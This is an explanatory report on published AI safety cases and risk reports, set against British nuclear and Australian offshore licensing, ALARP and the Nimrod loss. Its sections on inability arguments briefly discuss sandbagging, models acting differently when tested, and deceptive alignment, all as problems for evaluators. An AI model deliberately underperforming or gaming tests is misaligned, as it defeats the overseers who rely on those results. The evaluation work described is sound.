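# Published safety cases and the licence to operate for AI developers

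## Safety cases, safety reports and the kinds of licence a company needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Safety cases formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying the method to AI, and have since spread to oil and gas, railways, aviation, defence and self-driving cars. Nuclear power and offshore oil companies must satisfy a regulator with a safety case before they may operate. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now publish documents that serve part of the same purpose, although few governments require permission to release a model. Does showing the public and the government why a model is safe earn a developer the right to keep building models?

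Developers produce several kinds of safety document with similar names, and people use the word "licence" for at least three different things.

### Five documents about one model

Suppose a fictional company called Calder has trained a new model, Calder 3, and plans to sell access to it online. Like many developers, Calder faces the risk that its model could help a person with no scientific training make a biological weapon.

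Before release, Calder's staff recruit sixty volunteers who have never studied biology. Half use Calder 3 and half use a search engine to try to write out the same laboratory procedure, and the two groups do about equally well. Researchers call this design an uplift study because it measures how much the model adds. The test result covers only sixty people and one task, so it doesn't show whether a more patient user would have got more out of the model, or whether writing the procedure is the hard part of making a weapon.

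Calder also has a safety framework, a published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from all its models. The company wrote the policy a year before Calder 3 existed, mostly as if-then commitments. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, Calder will add filters, monitoring and stricter security. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the frameworks of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They observe that these policies typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Because a framework isn't about any particular model, someone still has to check Calder 3 against it.

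On release day Calder publishes a system card. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines system cards as descriptions of an AI system's characteristics and risks. Some developers still call them model cards. Calder's would report the volunteer study alongside scores on dozens of other tests, then describe the filters. Even a carefully written system card can leave readers to judge from this information whether the product is safe.

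In a safety case, Calder would have to make that decision itself and defend it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches such a document for a model that anyone can use online. The developer first sets an objective, which in this sketch is to keep the model's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. Calder would then argue that its model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event (an inability argument), and explain why the volunteer study and its other evidence support that claim. It would also state the conditions under which the argument holds. For instance, customers must reach the model only through Calder's own service, and improvements in prompting and add-on software must stay within a safety margin that allows for one year of progress. Calder would need a new safety case once those improvements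 used up the margin, or sooner if it let people download the model and run it themselves.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the model is unsafe and has to show otherwise. Buhl and colleagues hold that it must also justify the developer's framework, by showing that a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough to release. By that standard, Calder would not have a safety case just because it had followed its own framework.

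Four months after the release, Calder publishes a risk report covering all its available models and any powerful ones that only its own staff use. The term is used here as in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The policy provides for a risk report every three to six months, in which the company estimates residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after its safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the policy by the research centre GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

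A risk report can resemble a safety case in form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses one threat at a time and supports each assessment with numbered claims. A safety case fails if the risk is too high, but Anthropic may acknowledge in a risk report that a model poses significant risk in absolute terms and still go ahead, partly on the ground that rival models would pose much of the danger anyway. When that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's policy requires its board of directors and a separate oversight trust to approve the report.

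### Three senses of a licence to operate

Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, split the "licence to operate" into legal, social and economic strands, because companies have to satisfy lawmakers, the surrounding society and the market. Their evidence came from about 70 interviews in and around 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An AI developer that publishes a safety case may be trying to satisfy any of these three groups.

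A legal licence is a government permission without which an activity is unlawful. Australia's offshore petroleum rules tie this permission to a safety case. The operator of each facility must submit one to the regulator, NOPSEMA (2022), and run the facility in line with a version that the regulator has accepted. The operator either has this permission or lacks it, and NOPSEMA may withdraw its acceptance later, for example if the operator has not complied with a notice.

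Social licence is vaguer. It means the continuing acceptance of a company's activity by the people it affects, and no authority issues it. *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* (2026) treats it as the degree to which communities and other stakeholders approve of a project or a company. Managers at one mill told Gunningham and colleagues that they feared the public and the press more than any legal penalty. The same paper includes Monsanto among the companies that lost out. Monsanto restructured and changed its brand after European consumers turned against its genetically modified food.

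The economic licence is the continued willingness of others in the market to deal with the company. Gunningham and colleagues had mainly suppliers, customers and investors in mind. For AI developers, insurers belong on the list too, because an insurer that writes a policy risks its own money on its judgement of the risk. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes insurers that often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely a model is to make errors. These tests amount to an audit of the technology, and the insurers sell the policies partly as a way to reassure regulators and investors.

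These kinds of licence affect one another. A company that breaks the law may lose its social licence too. Many of the executives Gunningham and colleagues describe assume that a harm that is legal today will eventually bring public censure, government action and liability.

A company can have legal permission to operate and strong support from investors without being able to count on insurance for its largest risks, as Anthropic's share sale in the autumn of 2026 showed. The company needed no US government licence to release its models, and investors reportedly ordered about six times the shares on offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. In its filing for the sale, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned that it might not find cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially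 reasonable terms, or at all". The head of one specialist insurer told the Wall Street Journal that cover on the scale the biggest developers want does not exist anywhere.

### Who reads a safety case

A safety case's first readers are inside the company. Buhl and colleagues propose a process in which one team writes the safety case, another reviews it, and senior managers use it to decide whether to release the model. These readers need the whole document, including its weak points. Anthropic follows a similar procedure for its risk reports. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, and the company promises to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version left out too much.

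A regulator reads safety cases in confidence, so its staff can see trade secrets and hazardous details. Where the law makes permission depend on the safety case, they can also refuse permission. Buhl and colleagues also describe a weaker arrangement, in which developers must submit safety cases but the regulator cannot penalise them or restrict a release. Officials would learn how the leading companies manage risk, and governments could add stronger powers later if the evidence justified them.

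The public version has the most varied readers, including customers, journalists, competitors and would-be attackers. The most convincing evidence that Calder's filters work, for example, would be a full account of every trick the testers tried, including the few that succeeded, but that is also what an attacker would most like to have. Developers therefore redact (remove) passages from the public version. Anthropic's policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among its reasons for redaction. Anthropic showed the passages redacted from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) to an internal review team, technical staff and METR, an independent evaluator (an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its risk assessments). It asked the review team and METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

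Some redaction is therefore probably unavoidable, but it matters less in a licensing regime than one might expect. The safety case has force there because the regulator can withhold permission. The regulator needs the full text to make that decision, whether or not anyone else has it. An operator that expects confidentiality may even be franker about its weak points, though this would be hard to verify from outside. People who live near the plant never read the argument themselves and rely on the regulator's competence and honesty.

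That reliance has a drawback because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, outsiders have trouble telling whether the regulator properly reviewed a safety case that is long, technical and partly secret. Reviewers also have to use their own judgement, which leaves room for undue favours to industry. The paper's remedies mostly concern the regulator, which can publish guidance on how it reviews safety cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits. A regime can keep safety cases private and still be accountable to the public if enough of the review process is open.

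Confidentiality is harder to defend where nobody has the power to refuse a licence. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers who take part gain no legal licence because they don't need one, and the public cannot see what the tests require.

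### The position in December 2026

Frontier developers now commonly publish system cards and safety frameworks. The law requires some of this disclosure but seldom makes it a condition of permission to release a model. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and a South Korean statute all impose new duties, though Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how these laws would affect actual risks. Sanger (2026) notes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft, while OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a data centre than for the models it helps create. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, agreeing to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI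 Responsibility Accord*, 2026). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). No US regulator had accepted a safety case for those models, so none could withdraw its acceptance in response, as a regulator can in offshore oil.

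## How a safety case argues that a system is safe enough

If Calder wrote a full safety case for Calder 3, its staff would start with the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to describe the model and its training, state who can access it and how, and list the later changes that would require a new safety case.

An AI system's safety depends as much on the setting as on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own, because the hazards depend on the particular aircraft and the conditions it flies in. By their analogy, Calder is trying to certify the software. Its customers will use Calder 3 in ways that nobody at the company has thought of, so the scope of its safety case has to be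 very broad.

The top claim comes next, and the rest of the document has to support it. Other industries often set two limits for this claim. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, risk below the lower one needs no further action, and between the two the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this British test, a company keeps cutting risk until a further cut would cost grossly more than it is worth. Buhl and colleagues used a single number in their sketch, the yearly limit of one in ten million. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) decided against a number in *Safety case template for frontier AI* because nobody could reliably convert test scores into a probability of disaster. They claim only that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This is more honest about the state of the science, but somebody else has to decide what "unacceptable" means.

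Calder then has to list the hazards, or potential sources of harm. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, aviation safety tends to fail at this stage. They write that no modern aircraft accident came from a system that fell short of its safety requirements; the requirements themselves were at fault. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the chance that a single sensor would fail. If Calder leaves a hazard off its list, the rest of the safety case won't make up for it.

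### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety case's reasoning as a tree. In the claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) layout, they break the top claim into narrower and narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Evidence can be a test result, an expert's opinion, a company record or a mathematical proof. The argument is the reason why the lower claims or the evidence are enough to establish the claim above.

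Goemans and colleagues mainly use two kinds of step in their argument. The first splits a claim into parts. For example, a company might argue that its model poses no cyber risk because it poses none through any of the routes on a list. This works only if the list is complete. The second replaces an untestable claim with a similar one that can be tested. A model that fails a set of hacking puzzles is presumably bad at real hacking, provided that the puzzles resemble real hacking. The writer adds such conditions to the diagram as side-claims, which a reviewer can challenge. The diagram can also include defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

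Goal Structuring Notation, a rival layout, uses more kinds of box but serves much the same purpose. Either layout can make a weak argument look rigorous, so Bloomfield and Rushby set a demanding standard. The lower claims must logically imply the one above, and reviewers should accept a step only when they cannot imagine any new information that would change their minds. An argument about a frontier model probably couldn't meet that standard at present, but a developer that tried would find out where the gaps in its argument were.

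### An inability argument for Calder 3

Goemans and colleagues wrote their safety case template for hacking risks, but the same steps work for biological risks. Calder wants to claim that Calder 3 cannot give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. Because this is an inability argument, the claim has to hold even with the filters and monitoring switched off.

Calder first divides the claim into risk models, each of which names a type of attacker, a method and a target. One would be a person with no scientific training who tries to make and release a known pathogen in a city. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest attacks, since an AI model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. That rule may not always hold in biology, because a trained scientist might need only one piece of advice that would be useless to a novice, so Calder would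 need a separate branch of the argument for experts. Calder could ask outside specialists to review its list of risk models to show that it is complete enough. The reviewers should ideally include people from government, because some methods of attack are secret for reasons of national security.

Nobody can test the claim directly, since that would mean helping people to make a weapon. Calder therefore picks proxy tasks that are safe to test and that anyone making the weapon would have to be able to do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a set of questions about bioweapon development, with a threshold of 50% correct answers. Calder asked its volunteers to write out a laboratory procedure. It also needs to define serious help. Following Goemans and colleagues, it could compare novices who have the model with people one skill level above them who don't,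 such as biology students. If the novices still do clearly worse, the model hasn't raised them to the students' level.

A company in a hurry could abuse this step by choosing proxy tasks that its model does badly, so Goemans and colleagues suggest outside checks on the choice. An honest company can also choose poor proxy tasks. Failure on them is reassuring only if anyone who failed them would also fail to make a weapon, and a question that the model gets wrong may have little to do with making one.

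Calder's volunteer study could also have missed a real effect, because each group had only thirty people. If a fifth of the search-engine group succeeded, the model would have to raise the success rate to roughly 54% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The volunteers may also have tried less hard than a real attacker would. Calder would also want automated tests in which the model works through tasks as an agent with its own tools. An attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent and might get more from it than from a chat window.

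Calder also has to show that its testers got the model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call eliciting its abilities, or elicitation. Better prompts, a web browser or extra training can raise a model's scores dramatically. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought the best check was for testers to do the proxy tasks themselves, train the model on their solutions and see whether it still fails. This can still miss abilities if the testers have too few examples, or if the model can solve the task by a method that the examples don't show. A government with a large private data set might bring out an ability that Calder's staff could not.

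A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of this, but they included it in the template. Extra training is again the main check. This assumes that a model could resist the training only after a sudden jump in ability, which the developer might notice from the trend across earlier models. Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced system might resist it. A low score is therefore weaker evidence about a very capable model than about a less capable one.

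Even a sound inability argument goes out of date. Users find better prompts and build better software around the model, and a model that keeps learning from its conversations may pick up abilities it lacked at release. Calder can prepare by leaving a margin. If Calder 3 fails even much easier versions of the proxy tasks, modest improvements shouldn't make it dangerous. Buhl and colleagues' margin also covers further training with more than a tenth of the original computing power. The safety case lapses when the margin runs out. Goemans and colleagues also want written procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline in an emergency. They concede that a company would have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model, and nobody can effectively recall one that people have already downloaded.

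### What clean tests can prove

Much of this argument rests on test results, and simple statistics limit what they can show. Suppose Calder's testers make *n* attempts to get dangerous help from the model and get none. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of producing dangerous help, independently of the others, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would make such a run only 5% likely:

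(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

A model that gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 might be too high, because if people made a million serious attempts a year, about ten would succeed.

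Bloomfield and Rushby cite a far stricter target from aviation, which is less than one chance in a billion of a critical failure in each hour of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Engineers instead rely heavily on knowing how the system works. For instance, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb, because its core does not contain enough fissile material. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of argument much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Nobody understands a large AI model well enough to argue this way about most of its behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats tests of behaviour as a first-class component of AI safety cases, but Bloomfield and Rushby think testing from the outside gives very low confidence.

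The 3/*n* rule also overstates what most AI tests show about safety, because the tests don't meet its conditions. The trials have to be independent, but a thousand attempts by five testers who know ten tricks between them may be worth closer to ten trials than a thousand, because if a trick fails, a reworded version will probably fail too.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Calder's testers have a few weeks, while attackers have as long as they like and can share whatever works. Clymer and colleagues warn of rare inputs that never appear in testing but do once enough people use the model. Buhl and colleagues add that a model may change its behaviour to pass a test, in which case more trials of the same kind would hardly help.

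When skilled attackers try and fail to break a model, their attempts provide evidence of its safety, probably more than the same number of random requests would. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects safety cases to include evidence that a well-motivated team of skilled attackers failed. However, nobody has a reliable way to turn that failure into a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby want theories that connect testers' measurements with the claims needed in a safety case.

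### Arguments for more capable models

An inability argument stops working when a model becomes able to do the harmful thing. In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues, whose scheme AISI's researchers later built on, sorted the possible arguments into four types. They explain these with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk (inability), is in jail (control), or doesn't steal (trustworthiness). People may also accept that it is safe because the head of a good security firm vouches for it (deference). For AI, deference means accepting the word of another AI system whose judgement people have good reason to trust.

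A safety case can mix these types. Calder might use an inability argument for biology and rely on its filters for hacking. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from inability towards deference as models improved. They rated tests of dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but thought that a model able to automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of those abilities. Buhl and colleagues agreed that inability arguments were only a starting point, and found much less science behind the alternatives. AISI similarly wrote that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those available at the time.

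### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can look complete and still be useless. XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, had a safety case that was finished in 2005. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The defence company BAE Systems had written the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team had written the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

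The document the ministry paid for missed the main dangers. An extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* identifies them as the fire risks from a hot-air duct and from a modification for in-flight refuelling. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper skill and care would have uncovered both and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave also found that the ministry's team had given the project to a relatively junior person and had not read BAE's reports carefully. The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed because the aircraft had changed. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that the design flaws behind the fire dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989. Earlier incidents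 should also have been a warning.

UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government set up a military aviation authority and changed how it managed airworthiness. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but recasting them as "risk cases", which would direct reviewers towards possible failures.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, lists confirmation bias first among her criticisms of the method in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Clymer and colleagues cite her for a related worry, that safety cases often leave out important dangers and reviewers may not notice. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible,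 to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Some people doubt that the bias does so much damage. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on an engineers' mailing list, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. It may be because they have detailed rules and a long record of accidents to correct them, which reviewers of AI models mostly lack. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

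Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is to record the counter-arguments. Anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any point in the diagram, and the writers must either refute it or accept it as a residual risk. The defeater stays on file, so a later reviewer can see whether someone has already considered the same doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much each piece of evidence adds to what people believed beforehand, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. Calder's volunteer study does poorly on the second question because the two groups would have had similar results whether the model was no help or the task was so easy that nobody needed help.

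Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write an opposing risk case, so that the evaluator hears both sides before deciding, as in a trial. They suggest that regulators pay for this work to ensure the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser too, so formal independence is clearly not enough. The challengers also need time, access to the evidence and some reward for finding faults.

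Another reply is to state confidence openly. Bloomfield and Rushby separate how safe a system is from how sure the assessor is. An assessor who is 95% confident expects to be wrong one time in twenty. If Calder's argument needed ten independent claims to be true and its staff were 95% confident in each, they should be only about 60% confident in the whole. The inputs to this calculation are guesses, however. Graydon and Holloway wrote in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that they knew of little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of these techniques usually offered an example with a plausible answer, without a controlled experiment or a historical study. The numbers are probably more useful for finding the weakest claim than for producing an overall score.

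### What safety engineers find missing in AI safety cases

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York apply many of these lessons to AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but omitted much of the method. They mainly object that, in most AI proposals, the developer argues that release is safe only after finishing a model, testing it and finding nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft makers run tests too, but their argument also covers the decisions they made throughout the design to make an accident less likely. By this standard, Calder's volunteer study comes far too late, and the safety case should begin with questions such as whether Calder removed dangerous biology texts from the training data.

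The York researchers also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Engineers already regard a wrongly specified goal as a hazard, yet some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes. This leaves unclear whether a wrong goal counts as a hazard only when it could cost billions of dollars, and who decides.

They also criticise the diagrams. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a model poses no risk from new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence about monitoring and emergency plans, with no argument linking the evidence to the claim. That argument would have to explain why monitoring would catch a new attack in time. Goemans and colleagues list doubt about this as a defeater but don't answer it.

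Some of the criticism is less convincing. Feakins and colleagues object to Clymer and colleagues' use of risk cases because the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea, and because Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that a second document by outside experts would be a bad idea for AI. Buhl and colleagues had also described the safety case as a living document that starts during development, although only briefly, as the York paper fairly notes.

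Feakins and colleagues propose a risk assessment that runs from the first design decisions until the developer retires the model. The developer identifies each hazard, removes it if possible, and otherwise reduces its likelihood or severity. It keeps a log of the hazards, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues sketch how this would work for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model learns about these subjects from its training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback, adds further safety training because the feedback is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. The risk owner might also have to accept a side effect, such as the feedback making the model more inclined to flatter its users.

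The longer example covers these weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide its real goals. It lists controls for development, release and after release. This layout would make it much easier to see what a developer did and when. But it doesn't settle how much evidence each control needs, and it faces the same limits on testing as any other safety case.

ALARP is harder to carry over. Feakins and colleagues recognise that even a tiny chance of human extinction could make the calculated risk infinite, and suggest ALARP as a way round this. But ALARP compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it avoids, so if the harm is infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate. Calder could never stop adding precautions unless somebody first decided how small a chance of extinction was tolerable. Feakins and colleagues would have regulators, users and developers decide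 together what risk is tolerable.

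## How nuclear and offshore regulators use safety cases

Britain's nuclear regulator has long had figures for how much risk is tolerable, and its inspectors compare each company's safety case with them. They do this several times over the life of a reactor, because no single decision gives a company permission to build and run it.

### A British nuclear site licence

A company that runs a reactor in Britain without a site licence breaks the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The Act leaves the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) broad discretion over whether to grant a licence and on what terms, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). ONR explains how it uses that discretion in its guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026).

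To enter the process, a company needs a credible plan and a suitable site, and it must control the site itself even if a parent company owns it. It also needs rights over the land for as long as the licence lasts. For a power station that could mean several hundred years, because decommissioning may take decades after 60 or more years of operation. The company pays ONR's costs. It must have cover for nuclear accidents before ONR grants the licence, and a new power station cannot start licensed work until ministers approve a plan to pay for its decommissioning.

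Much of the guide concerns the company rather than the reactor. A site licence carries 36 standard conditions, and the company must have worked out how it will comply with eight of them by the time it applies, including those on training, safety documents, management systems and adequate staffing. ONR may ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the company runs itself as if it already held the licence and inspectors review how well its arrangements work. The company can hire contractors, but it must employ enough experts of its own to specify their work, judge it and reject it if necessary.

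The application describes the installation, the site, the organisation and the plans for security, emergencies and waste. It also includes a safety case, which can be fairly thin at this stage because the company has to show that the site is suitable but doesn't yet need the full safety report that justifies construction. ONR prefers to grant the licence early so that the company has to do the rest of its design and safety work under licence conditions.

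ONR's inspectors sample the safety case rather than check every line, and concentrate on the most serious risks. ONR must consult the environment agency that covers the site, and won't normally grant a licence unless the agency expects to issue its own permit. ONR can also make the applicant notify local bodies such as councils, water companies and emergency services, which then have three months to comment. The staff write a report with a recommendation, and the Chief Nuclear Inspector decides. If the inspectors find shortfalls, the company can correct them. If it fails to, the Chief Nuclear Inspector refuses the licence and gives reasons. The company has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask ONR to review the process, go to court for a judicial review, or apply again with a better dossier.

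Even with a licence, a company needs ONR's permission to pass certain stages in building and starting its reactor, called hold points. The first usually comes before the company pours structural concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, and by then it needs a full pre-construction safety report for that site. Others come before it brings fuel onto the site and before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. At each hold point the company submits a more developed safety case, with more evidence and fewer promises, and ONR lets the work go ahead if it finds the case adequate. A refusal at the first hold point costs the company far less than a refusal after it has built the reactor.

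The duty to have a safety case continues throughout operation. ONR's licence condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and conditions 14 and 15 require proper arrangements for writing safety cases and reviewing them periodically. In a periodic review, usually every ten years, the operator compares the plant with modern standards and checks whether its original assumptions still hold. Parts may have aged faster than the designers expected, for example, or climate change may have made floods more likely.

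British reactors have no fixed expiry date. An operator may keep running a reactor as long as its periodic review and safety case remain valid and inspectors find that it complies with the licence. ONR's policy is not to let a facility continue operating if ONR is no longer satisfied that the facility can do so safely.

However, shutting a site down doesn't always make it safe. Some waste stores left over from Britain's early nuclear programmes already pose risks that ONR considers unacceptable, or soon will, and stopping work would leave the waste in decaying buildings. In such cases ONR may permit work that temporarily raises the risk in order to remove the waste.

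### ALARP and the numerical targets

At each of these stages, inspectors ask whether the company has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The usual interpretation of this test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a miner's death. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* reduces the test to two questions: what more could the company do, and why shouldn't it do it? The company can reject a measure only if the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It may count the profit it would lose during a shutdown, but it can't argue that it is unable to afford the measure, because ONR holds all operators to the same standard, whatever their finances.

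The law does not define "grossly". At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), suggested that a company should spend up to three times the value of the harm it would avoid to workers. For the public, he suggested about two times where the risk was low and about ten times where it was higher.

Suppose an accident would do £1 billion of harm, and a second cooling pump would cut its yearly chance from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the reactor has 50 years left to run, the expected benefit is:

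0.00002 × £1 billion × 50 = £1 million

The company would have to pay up to £2 million for the pump with a multiplier of two, and up to £10 million with a multiplier of ten. If the pump cost £5 million, the decision would depend on the multiplier, which Parliament has never set.

ONR doesn't let companies rely on this kind of calculation alone. In most cases inspectors look first at relevant good practice, the precautions that competent operators already take in similar circumstances. A company can do something different if it shows the result is equally safe. For novel or unusual risks, good practice is only a starting point and the company has to argue from first principles. An AI developer that adopted ALARP would have to do this for most of its safety case.

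The figures for tolerable risk come from ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the guide its inspectors use to judge safety cases. There are nine numerical targets, each with an upper level, above which risk is unacceptable, and a lower one, below which it is "broadly acceptable". Three of the nine concern deaths from accidents:

| Yearly risk from radiation accidents at a site | Upper level | Lower level |
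| --- | --- | --- |
| Death of an individual on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of an individual off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The lower level for 100 deaths matches the yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' AI sketch, although theirs was for at least 1,000 deaths.

Inspectors use these levels to decide where to direct their attention. The legal duty to reduce risk applies at every level, so a company whose risk is below the lower level must still take a cheap and effective precaution, even though ONR won't usually press for it. A company may also have done everything reasonably practicable and still run a plant whose risk is unacceptable. Under ONR's guidance, an old plant in this position can keep running only if the operator has no practicable way to reduce the risk further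 in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it later. Otherwise, inspectors consider closing it.

ONR is now revising the figures. Its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps the risks of death in the table but renames the lower levels "regulatory focus levels", to make clear that they are guidance for inspectors and not targets for companies. The draft also changes some of the radiation doses. It would raise the lower level for a member of the public during normal operation from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, and the lower level for off-site doses used in designing against accidents from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts. ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

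Ministers had pressed for changes of this kind. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) contrasts the 0.02 figure with the 2.6 millisieverts that the average person in Britain receives each year from all sources, and says the low figure has led to costly upgrades with no health benefit. Raising it doesn't change the legal dose limits, but inspectors will stop asking for improvements sooner, so the public will depend a little more on the company's own efforts.

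The ALARP test may also change. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, quotes a judgment that called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. A government taskforce recommended in November 2025 that companies should only have to do what is proportionate. Ministers chose instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, after a consultation on how to do so without weakening protection. Under the taskforce's version, the £5 million pump in the example would probably be optional.

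### Generic Design Assessment and the UK HPR1000

A reactor vendor can ask ONR and the Environment Agency to examine a design before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. This process, called Generic Design Assessment, is voluntary and is based on policy rather than law (World Nuclear News, *UK HPR1000 moves to final design assessment stage*). Vendors use it to find out what the regulators object to before the reactor is built.

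GDA is also one of the most public parts of the British system. ONR's *GDA comments process* requires the vendor to publish its safety, security and environmental submissions on its website, except material it has to withhold for commercial, security or export-control reasons. Anyone can comment, and the vendor has to respond to relevant points. The regulators oversee the process and use the comments and replies in their own assessments.

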